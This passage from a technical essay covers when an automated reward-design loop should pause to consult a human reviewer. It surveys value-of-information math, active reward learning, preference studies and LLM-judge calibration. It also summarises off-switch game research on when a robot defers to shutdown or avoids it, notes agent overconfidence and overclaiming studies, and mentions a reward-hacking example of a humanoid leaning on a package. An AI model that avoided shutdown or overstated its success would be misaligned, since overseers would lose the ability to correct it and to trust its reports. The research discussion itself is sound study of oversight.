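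A person has to supply the payoffs, and comparing clips may not be enough to determine them. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives the example of a robot that learns how much butter someone likes in a risotto from their choices between pairs of amounts. With 30 choices it can reproduce the person's preferences, but it can't recover exactly how strong they are, because many utility curves produce the same ranking. Likewise, a reviewer who prefers one driving clip to another doesn't reveal whether the worse one should count as a loss of 10 or 1,000. Whoever sets the task should therefore assign a rough loss to a bad outcome before the search begins.

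The probabilities are the less reliable input, because they come from the loop itself. If the loop puts the chance of an acceptable policy at 0.99 when the evidence supports only 0.95, it will value the reviewer's answer at 0 instead of 35.5 and release the policy without asking. Better arithmetic won't correct an overconfident probability, which is one reason to audit some cases at random.

### When the person has the final say

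So far the reviewer has only given advice, which the loop can ignore. If the reviewer's decision is final, asking can do harm. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that aims to serve a person's preferences but doesn't know exactly what they are. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

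Acting is worth *U* to the person, who knows its value, and switching off is worth 0. If *h*(*U*) is the probability that the person allows the action, the gain from waiting is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[h(U)\,U\big]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

A rational person allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Δ is then the value of perfect information for choosing between acting and stopping. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad result. The release example is a game of this kind, with Δ = 95 − 45 = 50.

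Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a game to study when a robot has a reason to leave its off switch working. In the game, the reason is the robot's uncertainty about what the person wants. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting for a rational person to decide, and does worse by waiting for one who might make a mistake.

Human error weakens the result in the release example too. If the reviewer who is right 90% of the time makes the decision, Δ is 35.5, the same as the value of their advice. If the reviewer is right only 60% of the time, handing over the decision lowers the expected value from 45 to 37, a loss of 8 before counting the reviewer's time. As advice, the same answer would be worth 0, because the loop could ignore it. In this example, handing over the decision raises the expected value only if the person is right more than about 66% of the time.

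For a robot whose belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the paper derives

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[h'(U)\big]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

where *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. The first is the robot's uncertainty multiplied by how strongly the person's approval responds to the action's real value. A very uncertain robot can gain by deferring to a fairly unreliable person, while a nearly certain robot should defer only to someone who hardly ever makes a mistake. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

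The paper models human error with a curve on which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. That seems optimistic for someone reviewing videos. The dangerous force on the patient's arm, for example, was easy to miss despite the high stakes. In the release example, a reviewer who approves 99% of acceptable policies but also half of the bad ones is right about 97% of the time, yet their answer is worth only 24, less than the 90% reviewer's. A loop therefore needs an estimate of how often its reviewer misses the costly faults, because overall accuracy can be high even when that rate is too.

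*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers a robot that has information the person lacks. Even when the person is perfectly rational, the best joint strategy sometimes has the robot avoid shutdown, because the person could stop a good action out of ignorance. One remedy for a reward loop is to show the reviewer the data the loop already has, such as contact forces alongside the video. However, the paper also finds that limited communication can make the robot defer less, although it never lowers the expected payoff.

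Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, also argues that an AI agent might not value learning, or might value it but be uncertain that deferring would reveal people's actual preferences. A designer can deal with the first problem by programming the loop to pause. The second still applies, because the reviewer on duty may not be the person who set the task.

Alternatively, the loop could treat the person's decision as evidence. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers the person's preferences can always do better than one that follows orders literally. But the robot does worse when its model of the person is wrong, and the paper suggests that robots should decide when to obey while leaning towards obedience. A loop that discounts its reviewer's answers could likewise do worse if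 it underestimates the reviewer.

Making the loop more uncertain than the evidence warrants would not solve the problem either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty makes their robot more willing to wait, but that it produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. The loss from excess uncertainty grew as they gave the robot more actions to choose from. They also assume that the person is the robot's only source of information, whereas a reward loop can often learn more from further training.

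### Why exact values are out of reach

The formulas are easy to apply to one question and two actions, but much harder to apply when the loop can ask again, because the value of the first answer then depends on what the loop would ask next. Krueger, Evans and colleagues study a simple form of this problem in *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020, first presented at a 2016 workshop). At every step, an agent chooses one of several options with unknown average rewards. It always receives the reward, but sees the amount only if it pays a fixed fee. The agent aims to maximise total reward minus total fees.

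If nothing else changes, the best strategy is to ask for a while and then stop for good. An agent that skips a query knows no more at the next step and has less time left to use an answer, so asking can only have become less valuable. But a reward loop produces new policies in every round, and one of them could make a question worth asking again.

Finding the right moment to stop is the hard part. When every reward is either 0 or 1, the number of possible states of knowledge that an exact solution has to cover grows as $n^{2K}$, for *n* steps and *K* options. One of the paper's experiments had six options and 10,000 steps, which gives about 10⁴⁸ states. Penalizing the agent for each request for feedback also makes learning slower in principle. In the worst case, losses grow in proportion to $n^{2/3}$, compared with $n^{1/2}$ when the agent sees every reward without a penalty.

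Krueger and colleagues explain why the usual shortcut, valuing one more answer as if it were the last, makes an agent stop asking too early. A single answer seldom changes which option looks best, so its estimated value is close to zero and the agent never starts asking, even though a series of answers could well change the choice.

If A starts with a probability of 0.7, one answer from the reviewer who is right 70% of the time is worth nothing. But the loop could plan to ask a second, equally accurate reviewer whenever the first one names B. Two answers of B would lower the probability of A to 0.3, and the loop would switch to B. This plan is worth 8.4 and needs 1.42 answers on average, so it is worthwhile if each answer costs less than about 5.9. The loop would miss this plan if it calculated only the value of the next answer. The calculation assumes that the reviewers make mistakes independently,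 which may not be true of two people watching the same misleading video.

Krueger and colleagues' own rule looks at a whole series of queries at once. It estimates how many in a row the agent would need to change its mind, and pays only if

$$c\,\hat m<\alpha\,\widehat{\text{Regret}}$$

where *c* is the fee, *m̂* is the estimated number of queries, the regret is the expected loss from settling on the current favourite now, and *α* sets how eager the agent is to ask. In simulations with moderate and high fees, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it held up better than the others when the fee changed.

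They also tested larger problems in which actions lead from one state to another. In these problems, an agent can skip queries whose answers could not affect its plan. In an environment shaped like a long Y, every route passes through the same corridor, so knowing its reward is useless and only the two end states are worth querying. Methods that estimated the value of information for each state did best there. In a reward loop, a question about a feature that all the candidate policies share is just as useless for choosing among them, though it could still help with writing the next reward.

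In a different environment, a simple chain of states, the same methods collected more reward but asked so often that they did worse overall than methods that tuned a fixed number of queries per state. When the penalty for each query was high, never asking did remarkably well. The value-of-information methods also asked too little in early episodes, when there was most time to use the answers. Krueger and colleagues blame this on estimating each value from a single simulated environment, since even a useful answer makes no difference in many environments.

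These are small experiments, but the last problem probably matters for reward loops as well. If an answer prevents a rare but serious failure, a few simulations may all miss it. The number of remaining rounds matters too. Krueger and colleagues' formula for how often to query a state multiplies the estimated value by the number of episodes left, since the agent can reuse what it learns. But the formula assumes that answers arrive immediately, and a real reviewer may keep the loop waiting.

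### A test with clarifying questions

The closest practical test comes from work on language assistants rather than reward design. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) presents REVOIR, a method for deciding whether to ask a user what an ambiguous request means.

In the question-answering version, a language model proposes five things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then drafts an answer and five possible clarifying questions. For each question, it simulates the user's reply under every interpretation, updates the weights, writes a new answer and scores it. REVOIR asks the best question only if its expected score, minus a penalty for reading the question and replying, is higher than the expected score for answering now. The penalty is zero for messages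 up to a set number of words, then rises steadily, reaching 1 at twice that number.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the method on CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. One language model played the user, and another graded the final answer from 0 to 1. They mainly compared the method with a version that rewards a question for reducing uncertainty about the user's meaning, whether or not this would improve the answer. The table gives results for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. In the last two columns, the user could correct a wrong answer, and the count includes those corrections.

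| Method | Questions (answer final) | Score | Questions and corrections (user can correct) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Model decides when to ask, with no explicit calculation | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Asks until uncertainty falls below a threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Uncertainty reduction, smallest budget | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
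| Uncertainty reduction, largest budget | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
| REVOIR, smallest budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, largest budget | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |

The methods that ask questions differ little in score, and even a model that saw the reference answer and put it in its own words reached only 0.619. They differ more in how many questions they ask. REVOIR with the smallest budget scored about the same as the model that decided for itself, with half as many questions. The best score with final answers, 0.564, came from generating 20 responses at each turn and voting on whether to ask, but this used more than three times as much text processing as REVOIR with its largest budget. REVOIR used four to eight times as much as the simple method, which is worthwhile if a person's time costs much more than computing.

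REVOIR also relied on corrections when they were available. At six of its seven budgets, its total number of questions and corrections fell once users could correct a wrong answer, while the other methods needed more. The same reasoning applies to reward loops. If a mistake wastes only one short training run, it may be more efficient to train the policy and let the user object to the video, as the Ant's user did. If the run is long, or somebody will use the policy straight away, there is more reason to ask first.

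In the second test, an assistant had to cook in a simulated kitchen while respecting hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. With example users in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, compared with 44% for an earlier team's model trained to ask questions, and did so with about a fifth as many questions. It also scored about six points higher than an assistant that always asked. Asking less cannot explain that gain, so some of it probably comes from REVOIR's better tracking of the user's preferences. The comparison is imperfect because the other results come from the earlier team's paper and REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking.

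When GPT-5.4-mini decided for itself whether to ask and reasoned at more than low effort, it asked very few questions, and other reasoning models showed a similar trend. A loop's designer therefore shouldn't rely on a stronger model to call a person at the right time, and should build that decision into the loop explicitly.

Surprisingly, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher by answering at once than with any of the methods that asked questions. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from several versions of the film. The grading rules did not penalise extra answers, so asking which version the user meant would have added little to its score. A robot policy can't hedge like this, because the Ant has to lie one way up or the other. But a rubric that rewards long answers covering every possibility could make human clarification look worthless.

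The main experiments used a simulated user instead of real people. In a small check, nine people read logged conversations and judged whether the user would be satisfied. Their verdicts matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases, but they agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections, so the simulated user was probably too demanding. REVOIR's advantage mostly held when the simulated user gave a useless reply to a fifth of the questions. The method looks only one question ahead, so it can miss plans that depend on two answers, like the one that made the 70% reviewers worth asking.

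Nobody has tested REVOIR inside a reward refinement loop, and the main obstacle would be compute. An assistant can write a new answer for every simulated reply, but a loop would have to train a new policy for each one. An approximation that needs less compute would use the policies the loop has already trained. A judge could score all eight policies from a round under each plausible reading of the instruction, and the loop could then calculate how much it would gain by knowing the right reading before choosing a policy. If the same policy scores highest under every reading, the human's answer has no value for that choice. This method would understate the value of asking, because it ignores any better reward the loop could write after hearing the answer. It would also miss any reading the model did not generate.

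## Choosing the question and knowing when to stop asking

A pause can settle what the user wants or waste the reviewer's time, depending on the question. Suppose the loop has trained several humanoids to push the package. Comparing two that both lean on it would reveal almost nothing, but if one leans and the other uses its hands, a single answer could decide which reward to keep. Research on active reward learning, in which a robot chooses what to ask a person about its reward, offers ways to identify useful questions before asking them.

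### How an answer changes the loop's belief

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, study a robot that knows which features of its behaviour might matter to a person, but not how much each one matters. The reward for a rollout *ξ* is a weighted sum

$$R(\xi)=\omega^{\top}\Phi(\xi)$$

where Φ lists the features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars, and *ω* holds the unknown weights. The robot keeps a belief, which gives a probability to each possible set of weights.

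To learn more, the robot shows the person a few rollouts and asks which is best. People sometimes choose the worse one, especially when the options are close, so the method uses a model of noisy choice:

$$P(q=\xi_k\mid Q,\omega)=\frac{e^{R(\xi_k)}}{\sum_{\xi\in Q}e^{R(\xi)}}$$

Here *Q* is the question and *q* is the answer. If two clips have equal reward, the person picks each half the time. If one clip's reward is 3 points higher, the person picks it 95% of the time. After each answer, the robot multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the chance that someone with those weights would have given that answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

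Suppose a loop is designing a reward for a self-driving car. It assigns a 60% probability to the passenger mainly wanting speed and 40% to them mainly wanting a smooth ride. It shows the passenger a fast, jerky clip and a slow, smooth one. Whichever preference the passenger has, the clip that matches it scores 3 points higher than the other. If the passenger picks the fast clip, the probability that they mainly want speed rises from 60% to 97%, and if they pick the smooth clip, it falls from 60% to 7%.

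### Easy and hard questions

An older method, volume removal, picks the question expected to rule out as much of the belief as possible. Its score is

$$V(Q)=1-\sum_{q}\bar P(q)^2$$

where *P̄*(*q*) is the probability of answer *q*, averaged over the belief. The score is highest when every answer is equally likely. Two identical clips always achieve this, because the person can only choose at random. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same clip twice is therefore an optimal question under volume removal, although the answer reveals nothing. They argue that the method has worked in practice only because the search usually gets stuck on some other question before finding this one.

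Even clips that differ can be very hard to tell apart. In the paper's example, a robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely. To split the range in half, it asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

Bıyık and colleagues use information gain instead:

$$I(Q)=H(q\mid Q)-\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(q\mid \omega,Q)\big]$$

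*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has 0. The first term is the loop's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty when answering, averaged over the weights they might have. So a good question is one that the person can answer with confidence but whose answer the loop can't predict.

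The table compares two questions for the car's passenger.

| | Same clip twice | Fast clip or smooth clip |
|---|---|---|
| Volume removal score | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Loop's uncertainty about the answer | 1.00 bit | 0.98 bits |
| Passenger's own uncertainty | 1.00 bit | 0.28 bits |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 0.70 bits |

Volume removal scores the useless question slightly higher because the answer to the useful one is a little more predictable. Information gain subtracts the passenger's uncertainty, which gives the useless question a score of zero. The two methods take about the same amount of computation.

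### Simulated users and real ones

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in four simulated environments, including a driving game and a robot that tosses objects into baskets. In each environment, they simulated 100 users, each with a randomly drawn set of weights. Information gain recovered the weights faster in all four, and the simulated users made fewer mistakes on its questions, particularly the early ones. However, they made only slightly fewer mistakes on its questions than on randomly chosen ones, so its questions seemed easy partly because volume removal's were so hard.

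The researchers then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each method, without knowing which method had produced them. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also reported fewer pairs they could not tell apart and preferred the behaviour learned from those questions.

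These results support asking easy questions, but the method depends on its model of human choice. The researchers had participants rank the features beforehand to make their answers more consistent. A reviewer in a reward loop may be less prepared. The model also assumes that people rarely err when one clip is much better, but this assumption is wrong for faults that aren't visible on video, such as the dangerous force on the patient's arm.

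### When to stop asking

Bıyık and colleagues also give each question a cost *c*(*Q*), such as the time it takes to answer. Their theorem tells the robot to stop if and only if

$$\max_Q\big[I(Q)-c(Q)\big]<0$$

The robot should stop when every question's cost exceeds its information gain. The proof relies on answers overlapping in what they reveal, so a fixed list of questions can never yield more information than the sum of what each would yield if asked first. If each question's cost exceeds that yield, the total cost of any such list also exceeds its information gain.

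But the proof fixes the list in advance, whereas a loop can choose each question after seeing the previous answer. This can make the rule stop too early. Suppose a user wants either a robot's arm or its legs to move differently, and wants that limb to be either faster or slower, with all four combinations equally likely. The loop has two kinds of question:

- It can ask which limb the user means. If the user answers correctly 89% of the time, this yields 0.5 bits.
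- It can ask whether a particular limb should be faster or slower. If the user has the other limb in mind, they answer at random, so this also yields 0.5 bits.

With a penalty of 0.6 bits per question, the theorem's rule would stop immediately. Yet once the user has named a limb, a question about that limb's speed yields 0.89 bits. Together the two questions yield 1.39 bits, which exceeds their total penalty of 1.2 bits. Krueger and colleagues found a similar problem with valuing one answer at a time.

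In simulations, the rule stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. The researchers had used 100 simulated users to set the cost so that questions would stop being worth asking roughly when learning levelled off, then tested the rule on 100 others. The experiment therefore supports the rule given that cost, but doesn't show that the cost reflects the value of a person's time. The people in the user study answered a fixed number of questions, so that study did not test the rule.

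### More information, same decision

The rule values answers by the bits of information they carry, which may have little to do with whether they improve decisions. In the earlier release example, the 90% reviewer's answer carries 0.53 bits when the policy has a 0.50 chance of being acceptable, but it is worth nothing. When that chance is 0.95, the answer carries only 0.12 bits but is worth 35.5 points. Information gain wrongly ranks the first answer higher because it doesn't account for the stakes.

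Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, address part of this problem. Many different weights lead to the same behaviour, so a robot can waste questions on telling them apart. Their method instead chooses the question that will make the remaining plausible rewards agree most:

$$\max_Q\ \mathbb{E}_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[f(R_w,R_{w'})\big]$$

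Here *w* and *w′* are two sets of weights drawn from the belief after the answer. The function *f* measures how similar their rewards are on the property the designer cares about, such as how they rank rollouts. Once all plausible rewards agree on that property, more questions can't help.

Ellis and colleagues tested the method with simulated users on problems where the robot learns a reward in one setting and uses it in another. In one problem, the questions showed one model of robot arm feeding a patient, but the reward was for a different model. The new method beat information gain by up to 85%, partly because it accounted for the setting where the reward would be used and the information-gain method did not.

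*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) further narrows the choice to questions about differences between policies that could plausibly be the best. Its method gives little weight to uncertainty between policies with similar returns.

### Choosing between rewards

Choosing between clips tells the loop which behaviour the person prefers. Choosing between rewards can also be informative if the loop treats the choice as evidence, as inverse reward design does. That method assumes that a designer tends to write rewards that work well in the training environment *M*:

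$$P(\tilde w\mid w^{*},M)\propto \exp\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_{w^{*}}(\xi_{\tilde w})\big]\Big)$$

The reward the designer writes is *w̃*, and the one they want is *w*\*. The rollout *ξ* comes from a policy that follows *w̃* in *M*. A higher *β* means a more reliable designer. Applying Bayes' rule to this formula gives a belief about *w*\*.

A finished reward can leave out some of the designer's preferences. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is designing a reward for a flight-booking assistant. She would pay $5 extra to avoid a layover and $3 extra to avoid an overnight flight. Her reward penalises only price and layovers, but it picks the right $7 flight in training, so she doesn't notice that she forgot overnight flights. The assistant later books one.

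Active inverse reward design would ask Alice to choose between two rewards that ignore layovers. One would book a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants most, but her choice of the $8 flight shows how much she dislikes flying overnight. The method asks about the set of rewards with the highest information gain. Another version asks the designer to set the weights of one or a few features while the others stay fixed.

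Mindermann and colleagues tested both versions with simulated designers on flight booking and on a grid world with hot and cold objects. Each designer answered 20 questions about one training environment, and the researchers measured performance in 100 new ones. Even randomly chosen small sets of rewards beat ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Choosing the sets by information gain did better still, especially later, when random questions seldom addressed the remaining uncertainty.

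Any stopping rule based on information can end the questions too early. In one of the experiments, the true reward depended on interactions between features, but the method assumed a simple weighted sum. It became confident and still performed badly in new environments. Confidence makes further questions look uninformative, so the loop would stop asking while its reward was still wrong. The method also can't learn the weight of a feature that never appears in training.

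No real designers took part, so the study can't show how well people answer such questions. In a reward loop, it would probably be better to have people choose between complete rewards by watching the policies trained on them than to have people set individual weights, which they found difficult in the Lunar Lander study. The loop has already trained a policy for each candidate, so this comparison needs no extra training.

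### Changing the environment

Sometimes every plausible reward leads to the same good behaviour in training, so comparing behaviour there can't tell the rewards apart. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the system propose a new environment instead. The designer begins with a reward that works in a few environments. The system treats this reward as evidence of what the designer wants and looks for the environment that would most reduce its uncertainty, typically one in which plausible rewards lead to different behaviour. The designer watches how the current reward performs there and revises it if necessary, and the process repeats.

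He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. With simulated designers, the method led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or choosing the ones that looked hardest, with the most obstacles near the car. In one environment the method proposed, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles.

They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds with each method, and counted violations of seven rules, such as collisions and leaving the road. Rewards designed with the proposed environments caused the fewest violations on average. The experts also rated those environments as better at exposing bad behaviour than the ones that looked hardest.

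Some of the failures that the experts rated most serious broke none of the seven rules. In several of them, the car narrowly avoided a collision. An automatic check for collisions would have passed these rollouts, so it was worth having a person review them. However, there were few experts, and the driving task was simple.

The method has to plan behaviour for every plausible reward in every candidate environment, and He and Dragan say that running full reinforcement learning for each combination would be intractable. A reward loop could instead take the policies it has already trained, run them from many starting positions, and show the reviewer the cases where they behave most differently. This version would need less computation, but He and Dragan did not test it.

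### Asking before training

A loop can also ask before it has any policies. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes EARS, a system that uses two instances of a language model, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, to choose a small set of reward features. EARS then invents pairs of outcomes and asks which is better. For pandemic policy, it might compare fewer critical cases under a long, strict lockdown with more cases under looser rules. It picks the pair on which plausible rewards disagree most, but lets the outcomes differ in at most two features to keep the comparison easy.

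In tests on pandemic rules, insulin doses and highway driving, EARS produced rewards closer to the true one than those a language model wrote directly. Even an extremely detailed description of the goal often failed to help the language model. The answers came from the true reward or from another language model, so the idea that people find two-feature comparisons easier is still a guess. Questions like these could prevent some wasted training runs, but they can't reveal a fault that none of the chosen features measures, such as the humanoid leaning on the package with its torso.

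### Six videos in each of five rounds

In-Context Preference Learning, or *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), is a reward refinement loop. In each round, a language model writes six rewards, and ICPL trains a policy on each. A person watches the six videos and picks the best and the worst. The language model receives the rewards behind those two videos, along with training statistics and a summary of earlier changes, and writes six more. After five rounds, the person chooses among the five winners.

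This schedule doesn't require calculating information gain. Yu and colleagues count it as 49 pairwise comparisons. Each of the five rounds takes five comparisons to find the best of six videos and four to find the worst of the rest, and the final choice takes four more. They compared ICPL with three methods that learn a reward from people's preferences without a language model. ICPL did better on the harder tasks even when those methods had 15,000 comparisons, and they estimate that it reduces human effort by a factor of 30 or more.

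The table shows scores on the five tasks where ICPL was also tested with real people. Higher is better, and each score is the best of five runs. The version without feedback generated the same number of rewards as ICPL.

| Task | Best older method, 15,000 simulated comparisons | Language model, no feedback | ICPL, simulated feedback | ICPL, real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.231 | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
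| Ant | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| ShadowHand | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| AllegroHand | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

Even without feedback, the language model beat the older methods on all five tasks. Much of the saving therefore comes from the model's existing ability to write rewards, and comparing against the no-feedback version measures what the person adds better than comparing against the older methods does.

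Feedback from real people improved scores by 18.4% on average, while simulated feedback improved them by 27.4%. More than half of the average gain with real people came from Quadcopter, where the difference was much smaller than the variation between runs. The gain was only about 1% on Humanoid and AllegroHand. Only five volunteers gave feedback on these tasks, so the results suggest that human choices can help but don't give a reliable estimate of how much.

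The case for human feedback is strongest when a task has no obvious score. Yu and colleagues asked for a humanoid that would "jump like a real human". Without guidance, the robot usually lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. In the first round, a volunteer passed over a robot that jumped this way and chose one that tried to use both legs but never left the ground. Later robots bent both legs and lowered their upper bodies before jumping. A score based on height would have discarded the failed attempt that led to this jump. An earlier version of the paper, *ICPL* (2024), reports that 17 of 20 people preferred the resulting jump to the best one produced without feedback, although they compared only one pair of videos.

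### What a selective policy would have to beat

A loop that decides when to ask should match ICPL's results with fewer comparisons and the same number of training runs. On three of the nine original tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, the language model wrote a correct reward without any feedback, so a fixed schedule of five rounds would waste the reviewer's time on those tasks.

The number of times a reviewer has to return matters as well as the number of comparisons. ICPL's volunteers had to wait several hours between rounds while new policies trained. Selective questioning that halves the number of questions but still brings the reviewer back five times may save little effort. It should also beat a simpler arrangement in which the loop runs without feedback and a person picks the best policy at the end. That arrangement needs only one visit, though it would probably have missed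 the two-legged jump.

*Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents SPARQ, which asks for help only when learning stalls or gets worse. It has a fixed budget of questions and a waiting period after each one. Asking only when progress stops would avoid interrupting a run that is going well, but a robot that is getting steadily better at the wrong behaviour would never trigger a question.

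A selective policy should also beat asking about randomly chosen pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this while training language models with up to 7 billion parameters on preferences between responses. The selective method chose prompts on which the model was uncertain, then pairs of responses with a large predicted difference in quality. It had no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The extra computing would matter less if the labels came from an expensive expert, but these came from AI judges. Selection did help in one fragile case, the small model Gemma-2B, where it largely prevented the severe loss of general ability that random pairs sometimes caused.

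In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result by choosing pairs with large predicted differences in quality. They matched or beat fixed datasets with as little as one-sixth of the labels. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Oh and colleagues drew random pairs from the model's latest responses, which may already be a strong source of training data. A reward loop also draws its videos from newly trained policies, so random pairs could be a strong baseline there too. The loop's designer should test random pairs before adding a more complicated way to choose questions.

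## Reading signs that the judge is unsure

A judge already scores every rollout or response, so using signs that it is unsure to decide when to ask a person would take little extra work. Researchers have tried five main signals: a small gap between two scores, verdicts that change when the judgment is repeated, the judge's reported confidence, disagreement among several reward models, and distance from a reward model's training examples. Most experiments used judges of text, so applying their results to robot videos is an inference.

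### Calibration

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it compares ten pairs of videos and reports 90% confidence each time. It is calibrated if it is right about nine of them, and overconfident by 30 percentage points if it is right about only six.

Confidence usually varies from case to case, so researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error:

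$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here *n* is the number of verdicts and *B*ₘ is the set of verdicts in bin *m*. The gap in each bin is the difference between the share of its verdicts that are right and their average confidence. The judge that is right six times out of ten has an error of 0.30, and a perfectly calibrated judge has an error of 0.

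*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a well-calibrated judge is not necessarily more confident when it is right. A judge that reports 60% confidence on each of ten pairs and gets six right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to pick out the four mistakes for a person to review. Another judge might report 99% on the six pairs it gets right and 95% on the four it gets wrong. Its calibration error is 0.37, but sending every pair below 97% to a person would catch exactly the four mistakes.

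If the reviewer has time for only a fixed number of cases, the judge's confidence scores mainly need to rank the cases well. If the loop calculates the value of the reviewer's answer, the scores also need to be calibrated, because the calculation uses them directly as probabilities.

### Small margins

A reward model learns from people's choices to score responses or rollouts. The margin is the difference between two scores. Active reward learning uses a model of noisy choice in which a margin of 0.2 means only a 55% chance that the higher-scoring option is better. A language model judge provides a similar number if software can read the probabilities the judge assigns to the answers "A" and "B". Getting either number takes almost no extra computation.

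Such probabilities can be only a modest guide to errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer to a rubric question and writes no explanation. They measured how often a random correct verdict had higher confidence than a random wrong one. On six of seven sets of graded criteria, the figure was between 57% and 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. On the seventh, a set of learners' essays, it was 49%.

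A small margin can also be harmless, because if both scores are accurate, the candidates are almost equally good and choosing the worse one loses little. The loop should therefore ask a human about a small margin only if there is some reason to think the real difference is large.

### Verdicts that change on repetition

The loop can also ask the judge the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and count the votes. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used ten calls, so eight votes for the same answer gave a confidence of 80%. This costs about ten times as much as a single verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 trials.

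But a judge can make the same mistake every time. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 agent runs eight times each, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. A loop that asks a human only when verdicts disagree would not have asked in those cases, whether or not the verdict was right. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small judges and found that the more consistent one, LLaMA-3-8B, matched human ratings less closely.

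Swapping the order of the two answers takes only two calls and can reveal more than repeated runs. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports results on JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. Individual verdicts from the small model Qwen 3 8B matched its own majority verdict 98.7% of the time, but swapping the order changed its verdict on 36.7% of pairs. Stronger judges rarely changed their verdicts after a swap, with rates of 2.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.2% for Claude Opus 4.6.

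### Stated confidence

Asking the judge to state its confidence as a percentage takes only a few extra words, but most of the 14 judges that Tian and colleagues tested on JudgeBench were overconfident. The most accurate, Qwen3-235B-A22B, was right on 77% of pairs and had a calibration error of 0.12. GPT-4o was right on about half and had an error of 0.39.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions. Two beat the human tester on the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. A loop's designer should therefore recheck calibration after changing the judge.

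Models can be especially overconfident about their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini predicted success on 77% of tasks after attempting them but succeeded on 22%. Asking models to look for bugs instead of giving a general review tended to produce the best calibration. A reward loop may have the same problem if one model both writes the reward and judges the result.

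A designer with access to a judge's internals can avoid relying on what the judge reports. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe, a simple formula that uses the judge's internal activations to predict whether its verdict is right. The table gives expected calibration errors (lower is better) on two test sets that the probe had not seen in training. Repeated sampling used ten votes.

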